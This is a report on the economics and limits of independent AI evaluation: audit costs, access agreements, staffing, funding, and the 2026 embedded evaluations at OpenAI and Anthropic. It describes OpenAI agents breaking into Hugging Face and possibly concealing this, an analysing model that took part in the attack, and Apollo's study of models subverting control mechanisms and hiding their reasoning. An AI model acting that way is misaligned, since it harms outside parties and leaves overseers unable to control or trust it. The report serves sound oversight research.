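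They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. If the estimates are about right, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would roughly double or triple the cost of an engagement. It would also give auditors direct evidence, which they could use to check, for example, whether a company had reported only its most favorable test results.

### What one AAL-1 engagement would buy

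One AAL-1 engagement costs as much as the computing for 7.5 to 15 projects the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at $40,000 per project, or roughly 163,000 to 326,000 runs. The same amount would pay for 14 to 29 full runs of FrontierMath Erdős.

This comparison understates the cost of public evaluation. The $40,000 covers computing but not the time of the paper's more than 30 authors, while an audit's price presumably includes salaries. If the leaderboard took two years of researcher time at $150,000 a year, its full cost would be about $340,000. An AAL-1 engagement would then cost at most as much as one or two such projects.

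Even if they cost the same, the leaderboard and an AAL-1 audit would answer different questions. A business choosing an agent for customer service could learn from the leaderboard how nine models compare on accuracy and cost, while an audit of one company's system would tell it almost nothing about the other eight. But no number of runs through a public API would show what a model does with its safety classifiers switched off, or who inside the company can delay a release.

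### The first evaluation and the next

The first evaluation usually costs more than the next. A simple way to separate the costs is

*C* = *F* + *Dd* + *nm*

*C* is an evaluator's total cost, and *F* is its one-time spending on tools and tasks. The evaluator covers *D* developers, and starting work with each one costs *d*. It evaluates *n* models, and each evaluation costs *m* after setup.

Public evaluators can reduce *F* by sharing their work. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built the harness for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The harness is software that runs many benchmarks in a standard way, and it cut setup to hours. It also runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, so evaluations that used to take weeks finish in hours. Because it is open source, another team can use it without paying to build its own.

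FrontierMath Erdős benefited from the same kind of sharing. Volunteers and researchers had already written 50 of the 68 conjectures in Lean for a library that Google DeepMind maintains, so Epoch had to prepare the other 18. Since a program checks the proofs, testing another model costs at most $20,400 and needs no referees.

For a public evaluator, *d* is small but not zero. Developers' APIs use different settings for the same function, and these settings change. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several scaffolds after OpenAI removed an option from its API for two models.

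Tasks also become less useful as their solutions appear. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch can leave out those 17 for models that may have trained on the solutions and compare models on the remaining 51, but if solutions keep appearing at this rate, it will have to pay for new tasks fairly soon.

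*d* is larger with non-public access because the evaluator has to negotiate a contract, satisfy the developer's security staff and learn how the company keeps its records. Some of this work carries over to the next engagement with the same developer. For example, METR used its earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6 when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report.

Suppose an evaluator that already has its tools spends $150,000 once on each new developer (*d*) and $250,000 on each engagement (*m*). Its first engagement with a developer costs $400,000 and its second costs $250,000, almost 40% less. A first engagement with a different developer would cost $400,000 again. These figures are invented, and no evaluator appears to have published its prices for a first and a repeat engagement with the same company.

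Repeat engagements probably stay fairly expensive because much of *m* comes from skilled reading. A new risk report contains new arguments, and the staff who made the relevant decisions have to explain them. Brundage and colleagues expect prices to fall as work is automated and the initial cost of infrastructure is spread over several years. They also warn that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings.

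One study can cover several developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could spread the cost of designing the study over four companies, but it still needed access from each.

### One shared audit or thousands of separate tests

A high price per engagement may be misleading if many people use the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that in other industries, independent auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A bank, for example, can lend to a company without sending its own accountants to inspect the books. Similarly, one audit of an AI system might cost society less than separate tests by thousands of customers.

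Let *A* be the cost of the audit, *N* the number of customers and *s* the amount that each one saves by relying on it. The audit reduces total spending if

*Ns* > *A*

If an audit costs $600,000 and saves each customer $2,000 of testing, it saves more than it costs when over 300 customers rely on it. With 10,000 customers, it would save them $20 million in total. A widely used model has far more business customers than that, so the argument does not depend on the exact figures.

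But *s* may be much smaller than a customer's whole testing budget. An insurance company still has to test whether a model can read the company's claim forms, because no general audit will check that. Audits that include tests customers could never run themselves, such as those with the classifiers switched off, give customers new information without reducing their spending.

Audits also become outdated when the system changes. If a company updates its system often enough to need four audits a year, the annual cost rises to $2.4 million and the break-even point to 1,200 customers. That is still a modest number for a popular product, but a specialized one might not have that many customers.

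Relying on one audit is also risky, because a mistake in it affects everyone who trusted the result. Thousands of separate tests are wasteful partly because they repeat each other, but the repetition also gives people more chances to notice an error. A second independent audit would recover some of this protection and still cost less than separate tests by every customer.

Public evaluations can be shared too, which is the bigger problem with the argument. Kapoor and colleagues published their results and all their agents' logs, so a thousand businesses can consult the leaderboard without running their own evaluations. For questions that public information can answer, one shared public evaluation will usually be cheaper than one shared audit. The case for a shared audit is strongest when many people need the same answer and none of them could get it alone, as with the security of a model's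 weights or its behavior without safeguards. Even then, an audit that is worth its cost to society can be hard to repeat at the next company.

### Who pays

Customers pay for their own tests, and universities usually rely on grants. The largest evaluators depend mainly on governments and donors.

AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. The spending plans of DSIT, its parent government department, show that amount for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The budget pays for much more than testing models before release, including research into safeguards and grants to other organizations. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

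Those plans are already out of date. On October 24, 2026, the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article does not specify how many years the money covers, but if it were spread evenly over four, it would raise a £60 million annual budget by half.

METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would cover roughly 120 to 240 AAL-1 engagements if METR spent it on nothing else. But METR also plans to use the money to study AI capabilities, evaluate monitoring systems and investigate incidents. Donors may also pay over several years, so the total shouldn't be read as an annual budget.

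METR's money comes from donations. It lists foundations, individuals and AISI among its supporters, so it also receives some British public money. AI companies have given it access and tokens, covering part of its computing costs in kind. This support makes evaluation cheaper for METR, but developers could withdraw it.

Public evaluation depends on some of the same kinds of funders. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $600,000 for computing in July. The computing grant equals the top estimate for one AAL-1 engagement and would pay for 29 runs of FrontierMath Erdős at the standard budget. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its mission, mainly its public research.

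Developers' money can affect evaluations that use no confidential information about a model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the original FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI owns those problems and can see the questions and answers, except for a separate set that Epoch holds back. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. A rival developer could reasonably ask whether OpenAI's access gives its models an advantage.

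Brundage and colleagues worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they would require someone else to pay the auditors. METR already limits its dependence on AI company employees. Its founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees but excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of its funding. She also wrote that METR's main constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that because pay at AI companies was rising rapidly, METR's fundraising limited its recruitment.

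## Why is evaluation with non-public access harder to scale?

An evaluation with non-public access needs the developer's cooperation from start to finish, which is harder to buy than computing or staff. More money would let METR hire more people, but it would not get them access to a company that refuses it.

Scaling evaluation means covering more developers, models and questions, and checking them more often, without lowering the quality of the work. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Because these demands multiply, if seven developers each produced four important models a year, covering all four categories would take 7 × 4 × 4 = 112 assessments a year, not counting repeats after updates.

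AISI, one of the largest evaluators, assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. That is 15 a year, compared with 28 in the example. An evaluator could assess 28 a year by spending a few days on each model, but the results would be worse.

### A developer can refuse

A company can end any project that depends on its unreleased models or incident records by refusing access, whereas CAISI could test DeepSeek's model without asking DeepSeek. Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some major companies give outsiders almost no access to non-public models.

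Refusals also skew which companies get evaluated. The companies with the weakest practices have the most reason to refuse, so adding evaluators might only produce more examinations of the same few willing companies. Those companies could also become less willing. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones will take on burdens that their competitors avoid.

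A developer that agrees to give an evaluator non-public access can still limit the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. An evaluator could therefore have access at every major developer and still be unable to cover more questions.

### Ten evaluators and seven developers

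Developers usually grant access through one-off contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. An evaluator negotiating its first contract therefore has few examples to copy.

If *E* evaluators each want access to *D* developers, they need up to

*E* × *D*

agreements. Take ten evaluators and the seven companies whose safety policies Brundage and colleagues compare: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They would need up to 70 agreements. An eleventh evaluator would add seven more, and an eighth developer would add ten.

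Seventy agreements is the maximum, because some evaluators, such as a specialist in biological weapons, may not need access to every developer. Even METR lists only five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments. If each of the ten evaluators worked with five developers, they would need 50 agreements.

Non-public access takes work from both the evaluator and the developer. If an agreement takes six weeks to negotiate and a developer's lawyers can handle two at a time, ten agreements take 30 weeks. Some evaluators would still be waiting for a contract after the model they wanted to examine had been released.

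An agreement may not last long, either. OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November 2026, each with a separate scope, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's agreement covered misaligned behavior in a single large training run, and a second METR assessment still depended on the two organizations agreeing on its scope. If every pair in the example had to agree on a new scope twice a year, there would be up to 140 negotiations annually.

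Public evaluators need no agreement beyond the standard terms of use, which every other customer also accepts. Ten evaluators testing seven companies' products make 70 pairs whether or not their access is public, but the number is a problem only when each pair has to negotiate its own agreement. If all 17 organizations signed one common contract, most of that work would disappear.

### More people who know the secrets

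Each outsider who learns a company's secrets is another person who could reveal them, whether deliberately or by accident. If each person has an independent probability *q* of causing a leak in a year, the probability of at least one leak among *n* people is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that any one person leaks, is 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 5.9% for a team of six and 45% for ten such teams. If *q* is 0.1%, those chances fall to 0.6% and 5.8%. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, but the risk rises with every added person.

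Some leaks also cannot be reversed. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and somebody published the full model, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues list other ways that access can go wrong, two of which get worse as the number of engagements grows: evaluators' accounts may stay open after the work ends, and attackers may steal a trusted outsider's credentials. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. An evaluator that worked with seven developers would be a similarly attractive target, since one break-in could expose all seven.

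Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that their examples need not come from evaluations. Developers also already trust thousands of their own employees. If outsiders were as careful as employees, adding 60 of them to a company of 3,000 would increase the number of possible leakers by only 2%, which seems too little to justify refusing all outsiders.

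Developers have more reason to worry about outsiders who also work with their competitors. Someone who reads one company's training records and later another's may unintentionally carry ideas from the first to the second. The most sensitive information is often also relevant to safety. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings said this overlap had led to disputes and redactions. Even the METR staff with employee-level access at Anthropic cannot see its models' architecture.

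### The developer's staff and servers

Only a few employees can answer an evaluator's questions. In one review of a sabotage report, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. If ten evaluators each asked 24 questions about the same report, the company would receive 240. Many would overlap, so it could reuse some answers, but the most useful questions tend to be specific, which makes their answers harder to reuse. The employees who can answer questions about a safeguard probably also maintain it, so answering would take time from that work.

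Company staff have to keep an unreleased model running for outside evaluators behind access controls, often while engineers are changing the systems around it. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that evaluators often had to share a single rate-limited connection to a model, so they quickly reached its usage cap and could not finish large tests before release.

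Rare behavior is even harder to find when testers share a rate limit. If five testers equally share a limit of 50 requests a minute, the ten-hour search for a one-in-10,000 reply takes each of them 50 hours per prompt, so a tester with four days could finish the search for only one prompt.

A developer could partly solve this problem by paying for more capacity. But its employees' knowledge is harder to duplicate, especially if the company trains its next model before anyone has fully documented the last one.

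### Too few evaluators

The leading evaluators are small. An older job advertisement, METR's *Operations Lead*, describes a team of about 25. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays a later report that METR had about 35 employees and offered salaries of up to $503,000. In October 2026, METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article.

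| Organization or team | Staff |
|---|---|
| METR, October 2026 | Fewer than 50 full-time |
| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 |
| Apollo Research's team at OpenAI | 6 |
| Vals AI, October 2026 | About 30, up from 8 earlier in the year |
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff |

If METR placed six people at each of seven developers, it would need 42, leaving fewer than eight for all its other work. Even six per developer may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with a frontier company's internal documents. He says security auditors in large organizations find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and that nobody should treat the rest as checked.

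METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that a lack of talent limited the organization more than a lack of money. She had previously written that fundraising limited hiring because pay at AI companies was rising. Both could be true, because higher salaries can attract people from other organizations immediately, while training new evaluators takes longer. If METR hires an expert away from AISI, the total number of evaluators stays the same.

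Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, nearly quadrupled its staff and announced $40 million in funding in 2026. Its new employees don't need a developer's trust before they can be useful, because anyone can run such benchmarks on models already on sale.

A strict independence rule could exclude some of the firms best able to supply more people. Large consulting firms already have many employees, and Anthropic has chosen Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as an embedded evaluator. However, Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that some evaluators had published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial relationship.

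### Engagements last as long as the lead

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or one about every 50 days. If changes happen at random at this average rate, the probability that the lead does not change during an engagement of *L* days is

*e*^(−*L*/50)

| Engagement | Length | Expected changes of leader | Chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | 0.8 | 43% |
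| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | 52 days | 1.0 | 35% |
| METR's study of faster AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.5 | 21% |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | 2.4 | 9% |

The third column also shows how many teams would have to work at once if every new leading model needed an engagement of that length. Engagements of 11 weeks would require one or two teams at any time, and engagements of four months would require two or three, or 12 to 18 people if each team had six evaluators. These teams would cover only the leading model, not its competitors or the models that developers don't release.

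A report on the leading model can remain useful after another model overtakes it. The new leading model may come from another company, and findings about how a company handles incidents should last longer than findings about one model's abilities. Small updates may do more to make a report outdated, because companies often change a system without giving evaluators access to reassess it, as Brundage and colleagues note.

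Evaluators can respond by working faster, and some have had to. Several told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that testing before release is already too late, since a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. He may be right, but testing during training would require evaluators to examine several versions of each model, which would take more people and more access.

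### The next invitation

An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might not get access again. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary. He blames this for short testing periods, limited API access and expensive benchmarks. The first two follow fairly directly from companies' control over access, but benchmarks would be expensive even if access were a legal right.

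The pressure could lead an evaluator to soften a report without being asked. The evaluator might choose a less awkward question, describe a serious fault as an area for improvement, or drop a finding that the company strongly disputes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in Formosa Deportiva's article whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavorable report.

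Financial auditing has long had this problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators have even fewer potential clients, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

Adding evaluators could make evaluations less strict, because developers choose their evaluators and a company with ten to choose from can avoid the strictest. Adding developers has the opposite effect, because an evaluator with seven partners depends less on each one than an evaluator with two.

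It is unclear how much evaluators soften their reports to protect their access or income. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey and later received much deeper access to the company, so critics do not always lose access. METR also relies on donations, and it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. A commercial evaluator that gets most of its income from one client would have more to lose by criticizing it. Outsiders rarely see the first draft of a report, so they would struggle to tell whether an evaluator had softened it.

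### Evidence that nobody else can use

Public evaluations become easier partly because people can use and correct each other's work. For example, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* used METR's public code repository to check the tasks behind METR's time-horizon measurements, and identified 35 of the 46 families of related tasks. Eleven of those had solutions that were already public, and another ten used public tasks without public solutions, so for 60% of the identified families there was some risk that models had seen the material in training.

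A critic found a weakness in METR's work without METR having to give an interview or sign a contract, and other evaluators can now avoid that weakness. Critics cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November study in the same way. To build on that study, a second evaluator has to get its own access and start again from the original records.

New evaluators can build on earlier evaluators' public tools, but when the evidence is private, they may have little besides the earlier conclusions. This affects both the growth of the field and the reliability of each report. Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them, so other companies cannot easily find and hire the same people.

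### Foreign evaluators

A developer that fears espionage has reason to be cautious about evaluators from rival countries. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups as likely attackers in every category of risk they examine except accidental exposure. They also describe the US indictment of a former Google employee for economic espionage and the theft of AI trade secrets. That case involved an insider, but a company might reasonably worry that a foreign government could pressure an evaluator into doing something similar.

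Government evaluators may face more suspicion than private ones because some of them have national security missions. In 2025, CAISI took on the task of assessing rival countries' AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence. A Chinese developer would have little reason to show its internal records to an agency with that mission, and American developers would probably be just as reluctant to show theirs to a Chinese government institute.

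Evaluators can get non-public access to models from other countries. The UK's AISI, for example, regularly tests unreleased American models. Governments can also share results, which reduces the number of foreign teams that need access. In February 2025, FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described a plan in which the American firm Scale AI would test companies' models once, and the companies could share the results with institutes in other countries if they chose. The US and UK institutes had already published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, these arrangements are between allies and would be much harder between rivals.

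An evaluator's nationality matters less for released models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights on its own hardware, and a Chinese university could do the same with an American open-weight model. To test a closed product, a foreign evaluator needs only an account, although companies do not offer their services in every country.

### Which difficulties are inherent

About half of these difficulties are temporary or depend on current law, and so are not inherent to non-public access.

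| Constraint | What money, standards or law could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Law could require access | Developers outside the law's reach |
| Separate contracts | Common terms could replace most negotiation | Disputes over unusual requests |
| Leaks | Better security could make each leak less likely | Some added risk for each person |
| Developer's staff time | Companies could hire liaison staff and reuse answers | Questions that only a few employees can answer |
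| Scarce experts | Training and better pay | A shorter delay before new evaluators are ready |
| Dependence on future access | A right of access and independent funding | Informal pressure |
| Evidence others cannot use | Several approved teams could check the same records | The public still cannot check them |
| National barriers | Agreements between allies | Distrust between rivals |

Secrecy creates the risk of leaks and leaves evidence that outsiders cannot check. A company could remove both problems by publishing the material, but then the access would no longer be non-public. Other difficulties depend on rules that governments can change. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the United States, which made approval of new drugs mandatory after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, so that drug companies could no longer choose whether to have their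 products examined.

Laws can also block evaluation requirements. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that would stop US states from requiring independent evaluations of AI companies. He says Anthropic had been circulating the draft.

Other industries have scaled work that depends on confidential information, which companies routinely show to financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the specialists who test their network security. But AI evaluators do not yet have the established profession or standard accounts that financial auditors have. Auditing also still has some of its old problems, including conflicts of interest, despite major reforms.

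Brundage and colleagues' claim that public evaluations are "inherently easier to scale" is right in a narrow sense, since it holds as long as secrecy adds any difficulty that public testing does not have. But it does not imply that non-public evaluation must stay as small as it is now. Most of the current gap seems to come from negotiation, a lack of experts and voluntary access, none of which has to be permanent.

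### Public testing has limits too

Public testing is also becoming more expensive as models attempt longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR allowed each run up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs. That limit is more than 5,000 times the average cost of a run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

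Existing tests are also becoming too easy for new models. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can measure a model precisely only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the estimate of its time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The model was already on sale, and non-public access would not have given METR harder tasks.

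Replacing an outdated test can be expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that it had been asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy details of these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. A benchmark with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, before the cost of running any models on it.

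Evaluations need difficult tests with or without non-public access, so the cost of those tests makes both kinds harder to scale. Higher testing costs also shrink the relative cost difference between the two kinds of evaluation. If testing costs $50,000 and non-public access adds $200,000, an evaluation with access costs five times as much as one without. If testing costs $500,000 and access still adds $200,000, it costs 1.4 times as much.

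Public testing cannot reach a model that its developer never releases. METR could study internal models at Anthropic because Anthropic gave it access. Without that access, university teams could not have queried those models, however many teams there were or however large their budgets. As companies delegate more of their own research to internal models, public evaluators may test more products every year but a smaller share of the systems that matter.

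## What do the first embedded evaluations show?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI and published their report in August. METR placed six people at Anthropic in October. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms varied widely, even between METR's engagements.

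### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI contributed one of these questions, whether the cybersecurity test the agents were taking had encouraged their behavior.

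The agreement excluded the questions of how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, although METR had earlier said that such an investigation could cover both. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Readers could therefore learn a lot about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI was likely to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI planned for two days on site but invited the team back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, OpenAI supplied these after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. The team revised its report substantially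 after both return visits, so the two-day inquiry OpenAI first planned would have produced a noticeably worse report.

The team could check whether the larger set was complete because it also had a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. It picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because if 3% of messages came from missing agents, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) that all 100 sampled messages had a match. Both records came from OpenAI, but something left out of one would have been visible in the other.

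The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI employees, whom they describe as forthcoming. They could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for it.

The team of three had too much material to read themselves. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would contain about two billion words, which would take one person roughly 65 working years to read at 250 words a minute. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search them, spending about $400,000 in free API credits. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 engagement, so the computing needed to read a developer's records can be a large cost of non-public access.

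Wijk and colleagues say that relying on AI for the analysis left them less sure of their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. The AI agents they used produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check, and some errors went unnoticed for some time. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' behavior look more innocent than it was. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also say that they could not have done the work in the available time without AI.

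OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but the team could describe the scope and terms of its work. The team stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from redactions noted in the text. The team also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Reuters reports that the researchers had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings, but because this account comes from the evaluators themselves, it is unusually direct evidence that evaluators think about future access when they write.

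### METR's team at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given METR employee-level access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

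METR's position is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- **Tier 1:** Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Tier 2:** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact, and they can challenge its redactions publicly.
- **Tier 3:** Evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in Tier 2.

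SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in Tier 1. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. Anthropic describes its other partnerships as early-stage, and it was also in talks with Hugging Face.

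Starting new evaluators in a lower tier is a reasonable way to protect secrets, because the company can see how they handle confidential material before sharing more. But a Tier 1 evaluator needs Anthropic's approval for its report, and Anthropic then decides whether to promote it. This gives the evaluator a reason to avoid a fight over a critical finding. Publishing a rule that bases promotion on security and competence would reduce this problem.

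### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations with different tasks. Apollo Research's public terms are the most detailed. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the mechanisms meant to control them, which Apollo calls subversion.

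Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim affects how much to trust the others. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, finding no attempts would be weaker evidence that it had made none.

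thezvi, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. Each will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

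Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its findings. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the monitoring logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the statement.

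The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and from employees' honest mistakes. It could also make employees more cautious. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a statement, managers may be able to guess who made it, particularly since OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, selects which employees Apollo can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

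The other three agreements are narrower or less clearly defined. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a larger scope. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. The two organizations intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

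Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they process information. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and although it will publish some of its findings, they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This work may well make models safer, but it is closer to technical consulting than to an audit, because an auditor has to tell outsiders when a company has fallen short.

| | Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI (August) | METR at Anthropic (October) | OpenAI's four agreements (November) |
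|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3 | 6 | 6 from Apollo, other team sizes not announced |
| **Duration** | 6 days over three visits | No end date announced | 4 months for Apollo, 6 weeks for Transluce |
| **Access** | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, with other data on request | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessors have, but not model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records, depending on the task |
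| **Contact with staff** | In-depth conversations with 9 researchers | Shared office space, interview rules not announced | OpenAI selects the staff for Apollo and Transluce |
| **Publication** | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | No veto over findings, narrow redactions that METR can challenge | Apollo can explain redactions and refused attestations, Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |

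### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on September 12. OpenAI announced its four agreements two months later, and critics said the agreements did not match Altman's pledge.

thezvi makes the fullest version of this criticism. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He nevertheless welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluation team. The magazine's parent organization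 is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which it discloses.

Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said that during his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI does not appear to have responded directly to the November criticism, but its announcement contains a partial defense. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and expects more embedded work later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI also argues that some investigations need sustained work on site, while others need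 only a model or public documents. It had already said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins.

OpenAI's announcement ties the agreements to a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in late September. The one-page accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the accord with much less access than Altman had pledged.

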